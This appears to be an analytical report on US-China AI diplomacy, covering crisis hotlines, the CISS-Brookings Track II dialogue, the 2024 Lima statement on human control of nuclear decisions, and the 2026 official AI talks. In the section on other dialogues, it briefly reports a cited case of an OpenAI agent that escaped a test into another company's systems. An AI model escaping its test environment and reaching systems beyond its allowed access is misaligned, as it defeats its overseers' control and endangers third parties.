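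China has often chosen not to answer American calls during a crisis. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line. Wei declined to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and Alison McFarland of Princeton describe other cases in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader would not take President Clinton's call for several days. After two military aircraft collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.

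Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing sees crisis hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take risks near China. They add that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, while commanders in Jiang's scenario may have only minutes.

The paper discusses existing channels, and it also describes a case in which one worked. In the autumn of 2020 Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not planning a military crisis before the election. China feared an American attack and welcomed the call. The situation might be similar if an American AI damaged a Chinese network, because Beijing would urgently want to know whether the attack was deliberate. The objection is stronger if the faulty system is Chinese, because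 a Chinese officer would then have to contact Washington and admit an error, probably before the leadership had decided what to say.

A different design for the channel might help. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, who proposes a text-based line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi suggests using the channel only to find out whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and leaving blame for later. He proposes that each side use a short template stating when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident it is about the source, any signs of fakery, and what it has done to contain the problem.

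A duty officer could fill in some of this without negotiating, though a statement about who was responsible would probably need a superior's approval. The receiving side would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a deliberate attacker might also claim an accident. The entry on containment helps most with that decision, because the receiving side can check part of it. If Washington reports that it has shut down the faulty system and the intrusions then stop, Beijing has some reason to wait before retaliating.

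## The centre's part in Chinese AI diplomacy

Brookings has claimed that its dialogue with CISS prepared the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The claim is hard to assess without knowing what officials were doing in the same years. CISS has also built up other dialogues on AI, and its members argue publicly for cooperation with the United States, although a Chinese university centre has limited freedom to depart from its government's positions.

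### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, though he thinks it identified risks that needed more work. On the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

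Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima that November, but the official AI talks did not continue. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. The two leaders did not discuss AI in depth, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Some Chinese experts had wanted one for months. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

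On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can discuss how companies test their models, but they do not command nuclear forces or write the rules for weapons, so the subjects that CISS and Brookings began with had no obvious place in these talks.

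Xi was in Washington that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. But the two governments used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. By "super intelligence", Trump means AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, so a Chinese officer could reasonably wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a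 fault in an ordinary targeting program.

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

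### Who prepared the 2024 nuclear statement?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of discussions in the Track II dialogue with laying "the groundwork" for the statement, but gives no evidence for this. Brookings convened the dialogue, so it has an interest in showing that the talks mattered. The claim holds only if the experts discussed the principle before the governments settled it and their views reached officials. It would be more convincing if the statement resembled something the experts had proposed.

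The experts discussed human control of nuclear decisions before the summit. Hass and Kahl reported agreement on it in April 2024, and Schneider's scenarios had led the group to discuss nuclear weapons earlier. But officials were already working on the statement by that April. Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations had begun by the autumn of 2023. The CNAS article similarly describes "a year of grinding diplomacy", though this may have come from the same officials.

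Washington had adopted the principle even earlier. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Kahl, a senior Pentagon official at the time, may have brought the idea from the government to the dialogue rather than the other way round.

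The experts' views probably reached officials. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the two think tanks sent summaries to government departments. CISS also does research commissioned by the Foreign Ministry and other ministries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). What officials did with the summaries is unknown. Sullivan calls Track II talks "valuable" but no substitute for official ones, and he does not mention this dialogue. This omission is only weak evidence against the claim, because he helped run the official effort and governments seldom credit outsiders.

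The wording agreed in Lima can be traced more clearly to the governments than to the centre. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that the leaders also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase China had used in a 2021 position paper at the United Nations. The nuclear part matches a commitment that, according to SIPRI, Washington had urged China and Russia to make.

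The Lima statement's scope fits the dialogue better than it fits the American formula. The formula covers every action that informs or carries out a nuclear decision, while the statement and Hass and Kahl's summary cover only the decision itself. But American negotiators could have agreed to the narrower version because Beijing would accept nothing broader.

The statement also does not limit a use of AI that CISS scholars had raised concerns about years before. In an early report for the centre, which Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng described the fear that American AI could track mobile missile launchers and so weaken China's ability to retaliate.

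Washington did not need persuading, so any influence the dialogue had was probably in Beijing. Before the summit, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China had avoided direct official statements on the subject. Sullivan adds that Russia had opposed similar language, so China had to take a different position from Moscow's. Years of conversation with Americans may have helped Chinese experts assure their government that the proposal was not a trap.

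That would be a contribution, but there is no public evidence of it. Chinese experts had other Western contacts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings. "Groundwork" is therefore too strong a word. The experts endorsed the principle before the presidents did, but the record does not show that this led the presidents to endorse it.

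### What the statement changed

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were unlikely to hand nuclear decisions to a machine anyway. Sullivan answers that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Both could be right, because an agreement can be hard to negotiate even if it rules out little that either military had planned.

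Saalman considers the statement an advance because earlier Chinese documents had not specified which weapons must stay under human control. A year later, though, Beijing went back to its older wording in a white paper on arms control:

| Date | Text | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Chinese position paper at the UN | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
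| November 2025 | Chinese white paper | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| November 2026 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

The white paper does not withdraw the 2024 commitment. The phrase "all relevant weapons systems" may well include nuclear ones. If so, China promised more than it had in Lima. But Beijing decides which systems are relevant, and Saalman sees "an ongoing lack of clarity". China also publishes little about its nuclear command, so outsiders cannot tell at which stages people would exercise control. Saalman also finds the American position unsettled, because the Trump administration has put competitiveness ahead of regulation and issued no nuclear posture review in 2025.

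Two months before Lima, China had also declined to endorse a declaration from a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of intergovernmental conferences. The declaration emphasised the same principle, human control over nuclear use, so Beijing seems to have objected less to the principle than to the forum, which Saalman describes as Western-driven. If so, China will sometimes make a commitment in bilateral talks that it would not make in larger meetings.

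Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but it requires only that people be "involved" in those decisions rather than control them. An officer who launches a drone and leaves it to choose its targets is involved in the attack, but many lawyers would deny that the officer controls it.

### Fu Ying and Xiao Qian's case for cooperation

Fu Ying has argued for years that rivalry between the United States and China makes AI more dangerous. *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025) is her account of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. In it, she recalls telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in 2019 that if countries use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". At the summit, she blamed American efforts to block China's technology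 for poisoning the atmosphere and had no comparable criticism of Beijing.

In Paris, Fu shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. She defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, arguing that outsiders can find and fix its flaws. She was more worried about the secrecy of some large companies. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to identify.

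They were talking about different dangers. Outside researchers can help repair an accidental flaw in an open model, but nobody can recall the model once a terrorist has downloaded it. Fu's position also suits Chinese companies, which publish the best open models.

When Fu was asked why China had no AI safety institute, she said that the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new network set up with government support, was equivalent to those of other countries. But Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad, and they saw few signs that it would test AI models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its member organisations do run such tests. The association's address is at Tsinghua, and the researchers think Fu is closely connected to it, although its website does not mention her.

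Xiao Qian's September 2026 essay in *Foreign Policy* is more specific. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, takes three categories of risk from Bengio's report and suggests work for the official dialogue under each:

- **Misuse by non-state actors:** a list of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations should leave alone, and cooperation against terrorists and criminals who use AI.
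- **Malfunctions:** a joint technical group to compare methods of testing models and reporting incidents.
- **Systemic risks:** exchanges on protecting children and on AI's effects on jobs and education.

She expects the last category to be the easiest because it is the least politically sensitive. It would also do the least to prevent a war. For emergencies, she proposes that each government start by naming contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later become a crisis channel. She notes that the people who understand the most advanced systems mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act. A contact point would therefore need to reach both an engineer and a minister quickly.

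Xiao criticises both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared risks, she writes, but keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for substantive talks but has published no clear agenda for them, which leaves the Americans to shape the discussion.

Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel about three weeks after her essay appeared. Bessent had brought an American proposal for one to Manhattan, and other experts had also called for such channels, so the timing alone is not enough to credit her with the agreement.

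### Other dialogues and a wider agenda

CISS also held four rounds of talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, co-hosted by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. In one scenario discussed at the talks, a military AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. In another, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land, and participants had to work out whether its designers, operators or the officials overseeing them were responsible.

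According to the summary, participants consistently agreed that the risks are urgent and that dialogue should continue, both of which are easy to agree on. The recommendation to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages is more useful, although a military that fears an attack will be reluctant to act more slowly than its rival. The summary also recommends inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, as CISS and Brookings already did.

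In October 2025 the centre held a symposium in Beijing with more than 30 experts. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts "Symposium on Artificial Intelligence, Security, and Governance"* (2025) lists participants from nine countries, including Russia, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) sent speakers. In June 2026 Xiao appeared beside David Edelman at UNIDIR's conference in Geneva to describe the dialogue with Brookings. Events like these help CISS reach governments that are not part of the bilateral talks but would suffer from a war between the two powers.

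By then the emphasis had moved from weapons to dangers that both countries face from others. In Geneva, Hass said that AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure seemed the most pressing issue for the official talks, and Edelman added that Chinese participants were worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Xiao's essay discusses AI systems that behave unexpectedly and does not mention nuclear weapons. It cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that an open Chinese model helped to contain.

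Such subjects are easier to discuss because neither military has to give anything up. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The CNAS paper instead calls military AI "the most tractable issue". It argues that Beijing's use of AI against dissidents and distrust over the origins of COVID-19 complicate any discussion of misuse, whereas both countries want to avoid an accidental war.

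Xiao is probably right about where talks can start, since the official dialogue has begun with model testing and incident alerts. But cooperation may get harder when it gets into specifics. To warn Beijing that a model can help design a pathogen, Washington would have to reveal something about what its best models can do. Edelman himself doubted whether the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

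### How freely CISS can speak

*Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a study for the German research institute MERICS, classes university think tanks in China as "semi-official". These have some freedom in their research, but a parent institution supervises them, and the Party expects their messages abroad to match Beijing's, even in Track II talks. Chinese researchers at a 2023 seminar complained that they needed more and more permissions to travel or meet foreigners, and then found it hard to persuade anyone with official talking points.

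Grünberg and Stec also describe how Beijing can use a think tank to test an idea. A scholar presents it as a personal view to foreign experts, and the government can drop it without embarrassment if they respond badly. Their example is a private organisation, the Center for China and Globalization, but the method would work equally well in the dialogue with Brookings.

Grünberg and Stec discuss Zhou Bo, a CISS fellow and retired senior colonel who wrote in foreign newspapers that China was restraining Russia from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. His articles seemed to differ from the official line, and they offer three explanations: he was brave, the authorities tolerated his dissent because it was useful, or the authorities had arranged it. A foreign reader cannot tell which from the articles alone. Grünberg and Stec suggest looking at the intended audience, because officials are more likely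 to have shaped a message published abroad in English.

Xiao's essay appeared in an American magazine, so it calls for the same caution. Her criticism of Beijing is limited. She wants it to publish an agenda but does not dispute its policies. Criticising the state's use of AI at home carries more risk. After Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned about surveillance and a proposed national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, according to Lawfare.

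Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people who are cynical about Track II talks. Edelman replied that the talks are useful because they are deniable, which lets experts explore ideas that officials could not. He compared this to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in. He also conceded that Track II talks can never have more access than official ones.

This is a good answer to the objection that unofficial experts have no power, but only a partial answer to Grünberg and Stec. They worry that Chinese participants present their government's ideas as their own, and deniability makes that easier. Deniability also favours Beijing, because an American expert can criticise Washington's policy in print, while a Chinese expert who criticised Beijing's would be taking a serious risk.

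*Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era* (Jargad, 2025), a study of India's exchanges with these institutions, recommends going ahead with such exchanges but keeping expectations realistic. Even set speeches reveal the Party's priorities, and the meetings can carry signals when official relations are tense. CISS's experts have sometimes gone beyond set speeches. For example, their definition of meaningful human control is stricter than their government's standard for an acceptable autonomous weapon. American participants can ask them why the two differ, but only Chinese officials can say whether Beijing would accept the stricter rule.
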